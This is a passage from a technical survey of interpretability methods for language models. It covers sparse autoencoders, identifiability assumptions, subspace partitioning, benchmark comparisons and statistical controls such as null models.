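They measured how closely the learned dimensions correlate with known concepts in Gemma-2-2B. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match. The table compares their method with GemmaScope, a set of ordinary SAEs, and with a probe trained on labels.

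| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that differ in language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Refusal of requests | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The advantage is largest for correlated concepts, as the theory would suggest, but for refusal it is smaller than the variation between runs. These experiments used pairs from existing contrastive data sets. Joshi and colleagues say that in practice one could pair prompts at random, but random prompts can differ in every concept a model represents. The second assumption would then require at least as many dimensions as concepts, whereas Joshi and colleagues expect far more concepts than dimensions. The guarantee therefore seems to require some limit on which concepts can differ within a pair.

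The order of words in a text is another possible source of information. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) tested a method that uses this order on pairs of words that differed in gender, plurality, comparison, tense or negation. Within each category, the recovered differences had an average correlation above 0.86. This shows, for example, that changes of tense resemble one another, but not that tense and plurality have separate coordinates.

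### The SAE objective

An SAE needs no pairs or environments and relies on sparse activity. It computes a list of feature values *z* from a state *x* and rebuilds the state as *x̂*:

*z* = *g*(*Wᵀx* + *b*), *x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

The columns of *D* are the dictionary, with one direction of length one per feature and usually many more features than dimensions. The function *g* sets most values to zero, and *b* and *c* are learned offsets. Training minimises

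‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*zᵢ*|

where λ sets how strongly the loss penalises activity. A TopK SAE has no penalty and simply keeps the *k* largest values.

The penalty can rule out the rotation. The state (1, 0) has a penalty of 1 in the original coordinates and 1.41 in the rotated ones, where it becomes (0.71, 0.71), although both reconstruct it perfectly. The penalty can also favor the wrong features. If formal texts are almost always positive, a typical state might be (1, 1), which has a penalty of 2 as two features but only 1.41 as a single feature for "formal and positive". An SAE would then tend to merge the two variables, even if later layers use them separately.

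Recent theorems give conditions under which such mistakes cannot happen. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a large enough SAE recovers the true features fully and uniquely when they are so rare that almost every state contains at most one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows each state to contain a limited number of features and does not require the total number to be known, but it adds further conditions on how the features occur.

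Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) tests whether two SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn the same features. If they don't, at least one of them has not found the true features. Agreement doesn't prove that the features are right, since PCA returns the same directions every time, whether or not those are the true features.

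Nelson and colleagues prove that even with a fixed dictionary, a state may not determine which features are active. For example, if the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the state (1, 1) could be either the sum of the first two or 1.41 times the third. Two SAEs nearly agree if they reconstruct the states accurately, features that occur together are nearly perpendicular, and features occur in varied enough combinations.

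In artificial data with 4,096 random directions, 99.7% of the features active in either run of Nelson and colleagues' most elaborate SAE were active in both, compared with 11.3% for a standard TopK SAE. On states from Pythia-160M, agreement was 37.5% for the elaborate SAE and 39.8% for the standard one. Changing the standard SAE only to allow negative feature values raised agreement to 63.1%. The elaborate SAE reconstructed the Pythia states most accurately, so accurate reconstruction was not enough to make the runs agree. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training failed to find the best solution.

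### What an encoder assumes

An SAE assumes more than sparsity. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the function *g* also determines what a single feature can detect. The paper describes *g* as a projection, which replaces a list of numbers with the nearest list in some permitted set. The common function ReLU permits no negative numbers, so (2, −1) becomes (2, 0). TopK also limits how many numbers can be nonzero, so with *k* = 1, (2, 1) becomes (2, 0).

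With ReLU, a feature is active wherever *w*·*x* + *b* is greater than zero, where *w* is its column of *W*, so its active region lies on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network represents "cool", "warm" and "hot" by the numbers 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A feature with *w* = 1 and *b* = −1.5 is active for "warm" and "hot", and one with *w* = −1 and *b* = 2.5 is active for "cool" and "warm". No choice of *w* and *b* makes a feature active for "warm" alone. The SAE may still reconstruct all three states perfectly without having a feature for "warm".

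Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points in a plane, where each cluster stood for a concept. They scored features by F1, which is 1 if a feature is active for every example of one concept and for nothing else. ReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate, at every level of sparsity they tried. JumpReLU SAEs, which use a threshold, had the same problem.

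TopK instead assumes that every state needs the same number of features. In another experiment, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, the TopK error fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions. The other SAEs used more features for the larger clusters.

The researchers also designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose features respond to a state's distance from learned points. It scored 1 on both clusters in the plane, as expected, since they built it for data of this kind. It also had a perfect feature for each part of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. But SpaDE itself assumes that distance separates concepts, and it sometimes splits one concept into several. An SAE's failure to find a concept is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it, especially if the researcher tried only one architecture.

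### Concepts that form curves

The assumption that each concept has its own direction also fails in some cases, such as the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) gave Llama3.1-8B sentences that varied mainly in one property, such as temperature, colour or day of the week. The model's states formed low-dimensional curved shapes, which they call manifolds. Gradually moving a state from the centre of the "Wednesday" states to the centre of the "Thursday" states changed the output smoothly, so the model appears to use this arrangement.

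An SAE can represent a circle of colours in two ways. A few features can span the plane that contains the circle, so that their values together give a colour's position on it. Or many features can each cover a short arc, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. They trained five types of SAE on the model's states and found a mixture of the two that used far more features than the dimensions of the shapes required. Among the features for calendar years, some were active for years with a particular final digit, while others indicated the decade.

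Tiling brings back the problem of rotation. If colours are spread evenly around a circle and twelve features cover 30 degrees each, shifting them all by 10 degrees gives an equally good set, and there is no reason to call either set the model's own concepts of colour. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why SAEs trained on the same data find different features. The architecture also affects where the boundaries fall. When Bhalla and colleagues mapped which feature responded most strongly around the days of the week, SAEs with an activity penalty produced straight boundaries and TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, as Hindupur and colleagues would predict.

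Bhalla and colleagues therefore tried to recover whole shapes by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, after accounting for how often each is active. This recovered known shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for the uncertainty of scientific measurements. They call the approach a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

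### Form and content

Sparsity, linearity and independence are assumptions about the form of a representation. Like the objective of neighbor distance minimization, they don't specify its content, such as whether a layer stores *L*. We can still use them to choose between two hypotheses about content if the representation would have the assumed form under only one of them.

For example, if the four objects in hierarchical equality are independent coin tosses, coded as 0 or 1, ICA applied to the layer that only copies them returns *w*, *x*, *y* and *z* themselves. It would reject the 45-degree rotation that gave DAS a perfect score for *L*, because *w* − *x* and *w* + *x* are not independent. When *w* − *x* is 0, *w* + *x* is 0 or 2; otherwise, *w* + *x* is 1. The general assumption of independence avoids a mistake that would result from searching for *L*.

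Independence alone is not enough to identify the variables a network stores. If *L* and *R* are 1 for "equal" and −1 for "unequal", the answer to the task is *L* × *R*. With coin-toss inputs, *L* and *R* are independent, but so are *L* and the answer. Independence therefore can't distinguish a layer that stores *L* and *R* from the earlier circuit, which stores *L* and the answer without computing *R*. Assuming that the network encodes its variables linearly resolves the ambiguity, because the answer is not a linear combination of *L* and *R*. ICA would return *L* and *R* from the layer that stores them, and *L* and the answer from the earlier circuit. If the network encoded these variables non-linearly, ICA could give a misleading result.

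No assumption about form can separate variables that always change together, as topic and sentiment did in the earlier film and restaurant reviews. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also point out this limit in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) offers more hope for large data sets, since a few examples that break the correlation between two concepts can in theory be enough to separate them. Even labels may not identify a single subspace, as *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) found for gender and profession in BERT.

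A method that relies on form also doesn't name the variables it finds, and Joshi and colleagues note that automatic descriptions of SAE features can score well even on random structure. Such a method doesn't show that later layers use a variable either, since ICA could recover the unused comma number from the earlier example as easily as a variable the model uses.

The researcher's choice of inputs can also violate ICA's independence assumption. Suppose three quarters of the pairs in hierarchical equality match instead of half. Then *w* and *x* are correlated, and ICA can't return them as independent components, even though the layer still copies the same two objects.

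## What do sparse autoencoders and subspace partitioning find in practice?

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers judge SAEs by properties that good features should have. They measure how accurately the features reconstruct the model's states, how easy they are to describe, how well they predict familiar concepts, and whether patching them changes the output as intended. Two studies tested whether these measurements distinguish learned features from random ones.

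### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three versions of these models that had learned little or nothing. In the first, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In the second, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and randomised the rest. The third was the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so the same token never had the same input twice.

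They scored the features automatically. A language model read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a short description of the feature. It then received passages with some tokens highlighted and used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. The score is the AUROC of these judgments, and random guessing would give 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9b, the description scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the states of trained and random models about equally well in many settings. The gap in description scores was wider in the smallest models.

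These scores are accurate, because a random network still receives real text as input and its state depends on the current word. If a feature is active only on "river", then "the word 'river'" describes it correctly, whether or not the network has learned anything. The leakage occurs when a researcher treats that description as evidence of something the network learned. Heap and colleagues also explain how sparse structure can survive random weights. If an input is *x* = *Dz*, where only a few entries of *z* are nonzero, then multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but keeps the same few entries active.

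The trained and random models did differ in the entropy of their features, which is higher when a feature's activity is spread more widely over different tokens. A feature that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was usually lower in the random models and did not rise in this way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The SAEs had therefore found something different in the trained models that did not show up in the average description scores. But high entropy isn't evidence of meaning either, because it was consistently high in the control, whose features nobody could describe.

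Other researchers found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that description scores differed between trained and random one-layer transformers, which fits the wider gap in small Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because many of its concepts coincide with rare words, so even a random network passes them on. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or correspond to any single move.

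### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and restricted the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the feature's direction. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- A *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change, so the SAE learns only when to use them.
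- A *soft-frozen decoder* can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A *frozen encoder* has random, fixed weights, so the SAE learns only thresholds and decoder directions.

The table shows results for one type of SAE, with 73,728 features, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the most predictive feature, or the top five, can predict a concept such as sentiment. Editing is the RAVEL score as a fraction instead of a percentage.

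| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues report that descriptions of the restricted SAEs' features scored up to 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The restricted SAEs scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which did much worse than the trained SAE on editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did much worse on probing. Across two language models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

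The baselines are also not entirely random. For the frozen decoder in the table, the researchers drew the directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real states. The soft-frozen decoder can still learn to align partly with a feature, because a direction made of 0.8 times its starting point plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction satisfies the cosine limit of 0.8. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any particular feature, and training can raise this to about 0.6 within the limit. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point has almost no chance of lying within 0.8 of a given feature, which rules out close alignment but not this partial alignment. However, tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces the cosine that training can reach to about 0.3, lowered editing scores only from 0.73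 to 0.68 and probing scores from 0.66 to 0.64.

The editing test can also fail to distinguish between SAEs. At layer 19 of the same model, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the trained ones. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because it never changes the intended attribute and always preserves the others. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that random features are as good as learned ones.

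### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial states whose true features were known. Each state was a vector of 100 numbers built from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

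When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of states instead of in each state. It recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as researchers expect in language, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

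An SAE can therefore reconstruct well while finding few of the true features. The evidence from real states is less clear. Restricted versions of TopK stayed competitive with the fully trained version on Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage on artificial data doesn't carry over. But that conclusion relies on the same tests that their other results call into question. If the tests cannot detect whether an SAE has found true features, they could also miss a real advantage of TopK. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

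### Choosing the best of 65,536 features

Researchers usually find "the sentiment feature" among tens of thousands of features by picking the one that best matches labelled examples, but with enough features, one will match well by chance.

Suppose an SAE has 65,536 features, and each is active on a random half of the inputs, regardless of sentiment. A researcher tests them on 100 reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative, treating a feature as predicting "positive" when it is active and "negative" when it is not. Each feature matches the labels on 50 reviews on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A feature that is active mainly on negative reviews is just as useful, so the researcher also scores the reverse predictions and keeps the higher score. The table gives the chance that a single feature reaches a given score and the number of features expected to reach it.

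| Agreement with the labels | Chance for one feature | Expected number among 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or more | 5.7% | 3,728 |
| 65 or more | 0.35% | 231 |
| 70 or more | 0.0078% | 5.1 |
| 72 or more | 0.0013% | 0.8 |
| 75 or more | 0.00006% | 0.04 |

The best feature will therefore score about 0.72, even though none of the features is related to sentiment. If the features tend to be active together, the best score will be somewhat lower, because the researcher has effectively made fewer independent attempts.

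A held-out set fixes this. The researcher chooses the feature, and which class it stands for, on the first 100 reviews and then scores it on 100 new ones. A feature that matched the labels by chance is expected to score 0.50 on the new reviews, and will score between 0.40 and 0.60 about 96% of the time. A feature that really agrees with the labels 90% of the time will still score about 0.90. Choosing the feature on more reviews also helps, since with 1,000 reviews the best of the 65,536 random features would score only about 0.57.

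Korznikov and colleagues attribute inflated probing scores to chance matches of this kind. But random directions can also have real correlations with a concept, and testing on held-out data does not remove these. In the earlier review example, a state had 3 or −3 for topic, 2 or −2 for tense and 1 or −1 for sentiment. For a positive review, the direction (0.20, 0.30, 0.93) gives 0.93 from sentiment, plus or minus 0.6 from topic and plus or minus 0.6 from tense. The total is 2.13, 0.93, 0.93 or −0.27, so its sign is right for three positive reviews out of four and, by symmetry, three negative reviews out of four. A researcher who drew this direction at random would score 75% however many new reviews they tested it on.

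The 75% correctly measures how much sentiment lies along that direction, but it isn't evidence that the direction functions as a unit in the network, or that an SAE had to learn anything to find it. The frozen SAEs provide a baseline score for directions that were not learned.

### Neighbor distance minimization, step by step

An SAE's thousands of features give a researcher many chances to find a match. Neighbor distance minimization, the method of Huang and Hahn, divides a state into perhaps a dozen subspaces instead, so there are far fewer candidates to choose from. The method works as follows:

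1. Run the network on ordinary text and collect its states at one layer.
2. Divide the coordinates into small groups of equal size. In GPT-2 Small, 768 coordinates give 24 groups of 32.
3. Rotate all the states with an orthogonal matrix *R*, which starts as the identity.
4. For each state and each group, find the other state that is closest when one looks only at that group's coordinates.
5. Adjust *R* to make these distances smaller.
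6. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of groups, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Divide it by the number of coordinates in the pair, and merge pairs above a threshold.
7. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

If *ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of the rotated state *n* that belongs to group *s*, and *n*\* is its nearest neighbour within that group, the loss is

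(1/*N*) Σₛ Σₙ ‖*ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾ − *ĥₙ*\*⁽ˢ⁾‖

To see why this favours the right rotation, suppose a layer for hierarchical equality stores *L* and *R* as two numbers, with 1 for "equal" and −1 for "unequal". The four possible states are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the sample contains each once. If each number is its own group, every state shares its *L* with one other state and its *R* with another, so the loss is 0. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the first coordinates are 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. The two states at 0 match each other, but the other two are each 1.41 away from their nearest neighbour. The same happens in the second coordinate, and the loss rises to 1.41.

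Huang and Hahn also connect the loss to independence. Short distances to the nearest neighbour roughly correspond to low entropy within a group. A rotation can't change the entropy of the whole state, so lowering the entropy of the separate groups reduces the information they share. The method resembles ICA with subspaces in place of single directions, and like ICA it can't separate Gaussian variables with equal variances.

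They first tried the method on small artificial networks with known groups of features. In a network with 40 features in two groups of 20, it found the two correct subspaces, each with six dimensions. With more features, the result was close but imperfect, because training sometimes left two groups mixed in one subspace.

### Known circuits in GPT-2

Huang and Hahn ran five tests on a real language model, GPT-2 Small, using two tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out how the model moves information between positions. Four tests used indirect object identification, and one used a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In each test, they changed one piece of information in the input, such as the order of the names, and patched one subspace at a time at a site where the model is known to hold that information.

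If a subspace corresponds to the variable, patching that subspace should produce nearly all of the effect. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. With four subspaces, effects of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 0, (2, 2, 0, 0) give 0.5, and (4, 0, 0, 0) give 0.75. The maximum approaches 1 as the number of subspaces grows. A large subspace that contained everything would also score well, so they averaged this coefficient with two others, one computed after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension and the other after dividing it by the subspace's variance.

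| Source of the subspaces | Average concentration |
|---|---|
| Neighbor distance minimization | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE features ("Feature") | 0.56 |
| PCA, two ways of ordering the directions | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn consider a value above 0.6 satisfactory. In the test with years, patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid year by 29.7 percentage points, while patching the next most important subspace lowered it by 5.4 points. Before the corrections for dimension and variance, the clusters of SAE features had more concentrated effects than the subspaces did in two of the five tests (0.73 against 0.63 and 0.74 against 0.50).

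The known circuits play no part in the training loss, but the researchers used them to choose the settings. They tried 24 combinations and kept the one with the best average on the same five tests used for the final evaluation. The averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, so the chosen 0.71 is somewhat optimistic. Selection doesn't explain the whole lead over the best baseline, which scored 0.56, because the mean over all 24 combinations is about 0.63 and 22 of them beat the baseline. Training on states from a different collection of text lowered the best setting's score to 0.61.

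The most convincing single result concerns the previous word. At layer 4, patching one subspace had an effect of 3.60 on the model's preference between the two names, and the second-largest effect was 0.03. To interpret this subspace, Huang and Hahn searched for texts where its value was similar to its value for a given token. These texts usually had the same previous word and little else in common. The objective did not build in this result, and the patching test supports the interpretation independently of the texts that suggested it.

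The names given to the other subspaces have less support. Of the eleven at that layer, five seemed to encode slightly different mixtures of the most recent words, one encoded position in the text, and one the general topic. Another usually encoded the current word but switched to signalling repetition when an uncommon word had appeared earlier in the text. Two had no clear interpretation. The researchers sometimes had to accept less similar texts to find enough examples, which makes it easier for a person to read a pattern into them.

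### Stored facts and facts in the prompt

Nobody has worked out circuits in comparable detail for larger models, so Huang and Hahn tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B with prompts that should engage two mechanisms. One prompt contains the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed later by a question about his field. The model can answer "Physics" from what it learned in training or copy "Literature" from the prompt.

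The researchers then made two altered prompts. In the first, they replaced both mentions of Planck with an invented person, so the model had no stored fact about the person but could still use the statement in the prompt. In the second, they replaced only the first mention, which left the stored fact available but broke the link to the false statement.

Without intervention, Qwen chose the answer in the prompt about 60% of the time. Patching one 256-dimensional subspace from the first altered prompt raised this to 100%. Patching the same subspace from the second altered prompt did not change how often Qwen gave the stored answer. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, also affected only how often Qwen used the prompt's answer. Gemma also had subspaces with one-sided effects. When the researchers divided the states by PCA, a random rotation or the original coordinates, subspaces with a larger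 effect on one kind of answer usually had a larger effect on the other.

This is good evidence that the partition separates something the models use, but it doesn't show what each subspace contains. A subspace that affects copying might hold the false fact, the name the model uses to look it up, or a signal that the name appeared earlier. The researchers also tried several settings for each model and kept the best one.

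The method's assumptions limit what it can find:

- Different variables must occupy perpendicular subspaces, and the same division must apply at every position in a text.
- A variable must be nearly independent of the others, or the method will merge them. A city's country largely determines its continent, for example, so Huang and Hahn did not expect the two to have separate subspaces.
- The starting groups had at least 32 dimensions, so a variable with few values, such as sentiment, would probably share its group with others.

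### RAVEL with more supervision

A researcher who wants to separate country from continent has to provide information about how they differ. Huang and colleagues did this in RAVEL with a multi-task version of DAS. Ordinary DAS trains on examples where patching should change the target attribute. The multi-task version adds examples where patching should leave another attribute unchanged, so its loss covers both halves of the benchmark's score. This raised the score from 56.5 to 60.1 on new entities and from 57.3 to 65.6 on new prompts.

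They also trained a mask that chooses individual neurons to patch, using the same target outputs as DAS. It scored 52.2 on new entities, compared with 48.6 for an SAE whose features they had selected with attribute labels. Neurons are generally thought to be poor units of meaning, so the result suggests that how the selection is supervised can matter more than which features are available. Even so, all five supervised methods did poorly on the same pairs, such as country and language, which may reflect how Llama2-7B stores them.

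### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in supervision in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They call PCA and SAEs unsupervised because these methods produce features without a high-level causal model. But to choose which features to patch, they trained a mask on the outputs that the high-level model predicts, the same information DAS receives.

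*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) gives an updated comparison that includes two new variants of DAS. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The variables are a city's continent and country, the carried digit in two-digit addition, and the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

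| Method | Continent | Country | Carry | Position of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) | 46 (68) |
| Mask over PCA directions | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) | 53 (74) |
| Mask over SAE features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) | 58 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) | 66 (73) |
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) |
| DAS with a tanh function | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 53 (65) | – |
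| DAS with a small network and tanh | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | – | 81 (94) |

SAE features did worse than plain neurons on all four variables, and Mueller and colleagues likewise conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose. Lack of supervision can't explain the difference here, because both had masks trained on the same targets. One possible reason, which Huang and colleagues raise about SAEs in general, is that an SAE doesn't reconstruct the state perfectly, so encoding and decoding a state can alter it even before any patch.

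The trained mask also helps explain why SAEs with nearly random directions did well at editing in the study by Korznikov and colleagues, who selected features in the same way. A mask over 73,728 features can combine many directions that mean little individually into a patch with the desired effect. Part of the SAEs' success is therefore due to the mask, which was trained on labelled outcomes.

DAS outperformed the older methods on every variable in the table, but not in every model. For the carried digit in Gemma-2 2B, its best layer scored 35, the same as copying the whole state, while masks over neurons, PCA directions and SAE features reached 43 or 44.

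The two new variants add a non-linear function while DAS is learning its directions. On average, they scored 8 to 12 points higher than DAS for continent and country, but the simpler one did no better than DAS for the carried digit. The more flexible variant did no better than the simpler one on the city attributes, so extra flexibility alone doesn't explain the higher scores. Arad and colleagues still warn that the non-linear function may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and ask for more controls before anyone treats higher scores as better explanations.

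## How can one test whether a result came from the method?

A control repeats an analysis after changing something that should affect the result. For example, if a researcher shuffles the labels, the network stays the same but the hypothesis no longer fits the inputs. A method that still scores well can therefore fit arbitrary answers. Shuffling doesn't show whether a slightly wrong hypothesis would have scored just as well. Other controls also miss some mistakes, so researchers have to choose controls based on the mistake they want to rule out.

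### One mistake under five tests

In the hierarchical equality network whose first layer only copies the four objects, the later layers do all the comparing. A rotation by 45 degrees still gives an IIA of 100% for the hypothesis that the first layer stores *L* (whether *w* and *x* are equal). This is a useful test case because we know what is wrong with the result. The table shows what five common tests would give.

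| Test | Result | Reveals the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Train the rotation on random targets | IIA close to 50% | No |
| Give a small network random weights | IIA close to 50% | No |
| Use new pairs of inputs | IIA of 100% | No |
| Copy both *w* and *x* instead | Same answers as before | No |
| Test a rival, that the layer stores the first object | IIA of 100% for the rival | Yes |

A rotation of four numbers has only six free angles, so it cannot fit random answers for 256 pairs of inputs. Testing on new pairs doesn't help, because the rotation works for every pair. Copying both objects gives the same answers because the later layers use only *w* − *x*. Testing the rival hypothesis reveals the mistake, because swapping *w* alone produces every output that the first-object model predicts. The perfect score for *L* is therefore no reason to prefer *L*.

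Other mistakes call for other tests:

| Test | Fault it can detect | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled or arbitrary labels | A map that can fit any answers | A wrong hypothesis that resembles the right one |
| Randomised network | A result that the input text or the architecture produces without training | A result that depends on training but not on the hypothesised variable |
| Plausible rival hypotheses | A score that several algorithms share | A rival that nobody thought of |
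| New inputs and new values | Chance matches, and maps that memorise names or cities | A mistake that applies equally to old and new inputs |
| Planted mechanism | A method that misses a known variable or reports a false one | Mechanisms unlike the planted one |
| Whole-state patching | An effect that the network does not produce at that site | An effect of the right size for the wrong variable |

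### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts such tests into a statistical framework. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues showed that a dead salmon's brain seemed active only because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. Such a correction also removes the simplest false findings in neural networks, but it does not remove results that are equally far above chance in trained and random networks.

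The framework treats an explanation as an estimate. The researcher chooses the questions about the network that an explanation should answer, the explanations to consider, and the measure of error. The method then searches for the explanation with the lowest average error. For DAS, the questions are what the network outputs after each interchange intervention, and the possible explanations are the ways of matching a high-level model to subspaces. If a wrong output counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the average error is 1 − IIA.

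Researchers usually report IIA as a single number, with no estimate of its uncertainty. An IIA of 0.90 on 100 independent pairs has a 95% interval of about 0.84 to 0.96. The interval is wider if many pairs share the same inputs, and it doesn't account for variation between random starting points.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can fail. The examples below come from earlier cases.

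| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The best of 65,536 features matches 100 reviews by chance | New data, several seeds, correction for the number of comparisons |
| Misspecification: no allowed explanation fits well | A linear map cannot swap the second symbol in an "onion" representation | Reporting the remaining error, trying a wider class of maps |
| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | *L* and the first object both score 100% | More varied interventions, a narrower class of maps, reporting every explanation that fits |
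| Mismatch between measure and claim | A probe detects the comma number, and the researcher concludes that the network uses it | Null models, a measure that suits the claim |

The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems and illustrates it with a tiny network. The network copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, into two units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose a researcher looks for the part that produces this behaviour by setting everything else to 0. Keeping only *A* reproduces the behaviour, and so does keeping only *B*. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle which unit is responsible, because the two are interchangeable.

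Intervening on single units distinguishes the candidate explanations. When *X* is 0, setting *A* to 1 makes the network output 1, but an explanation that contains only *B* still predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that contains only *A*, which leaves only the explanation with both units. Adding interventions can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

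### Null models of several strengths

A null model lacks the proposed mechanism but keeps other properties of the network. The more of these properties it keeps, the more specific a conclusion one can draw from comparing it with the network.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a higher score for the real network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and the inputs | The result depends on the real labels |
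| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | Training contributed something |
| Random layers after trained embeddings | The vectors for individual tokens as well | The layers contributed something beyond those vectors |
| One random block | The rest of the trained network | That block contributed something |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network had learned by then | Later training contributed something |
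| Randomly rotated states | All distances and angles between states | The result depends on the original axes |

The last null, which rotates the states, suits claims about individual neurons. It would be useless for a linear probe, because applying the same rotation to the probe's weights can give the same accuracy.

To turn the comparison into a test, the researcher runs the entire method on *B* null models and computes

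*p* = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real network) / (*B* + 1)

If the real network outperforms all 20 null models, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 null models, the smallest possible *p* is about 0.01.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probes, each with 100 null models. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomly initialised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of this information is already available in the individual words and remains after passing through random layers.

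The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the states of Pythia-160m. The null models kept the trained embeddings but had random layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained model's last layers did better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations of the null scores. Most of the probe's success therefore came from the embeddings, but the later layers also contributed.

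### Why beating a random network is a low bar

If a result is stronger in a trained network than in one with random weights, something the network learned must contribute to it. But training changes almost everything about a network, so the learned structure may have little to do with the hypothesis. In BERT, DAS scored far higher with trained weights than with random ones, but this difference alone could not show whether DAS had found an entailment variable or a pair of word identities.

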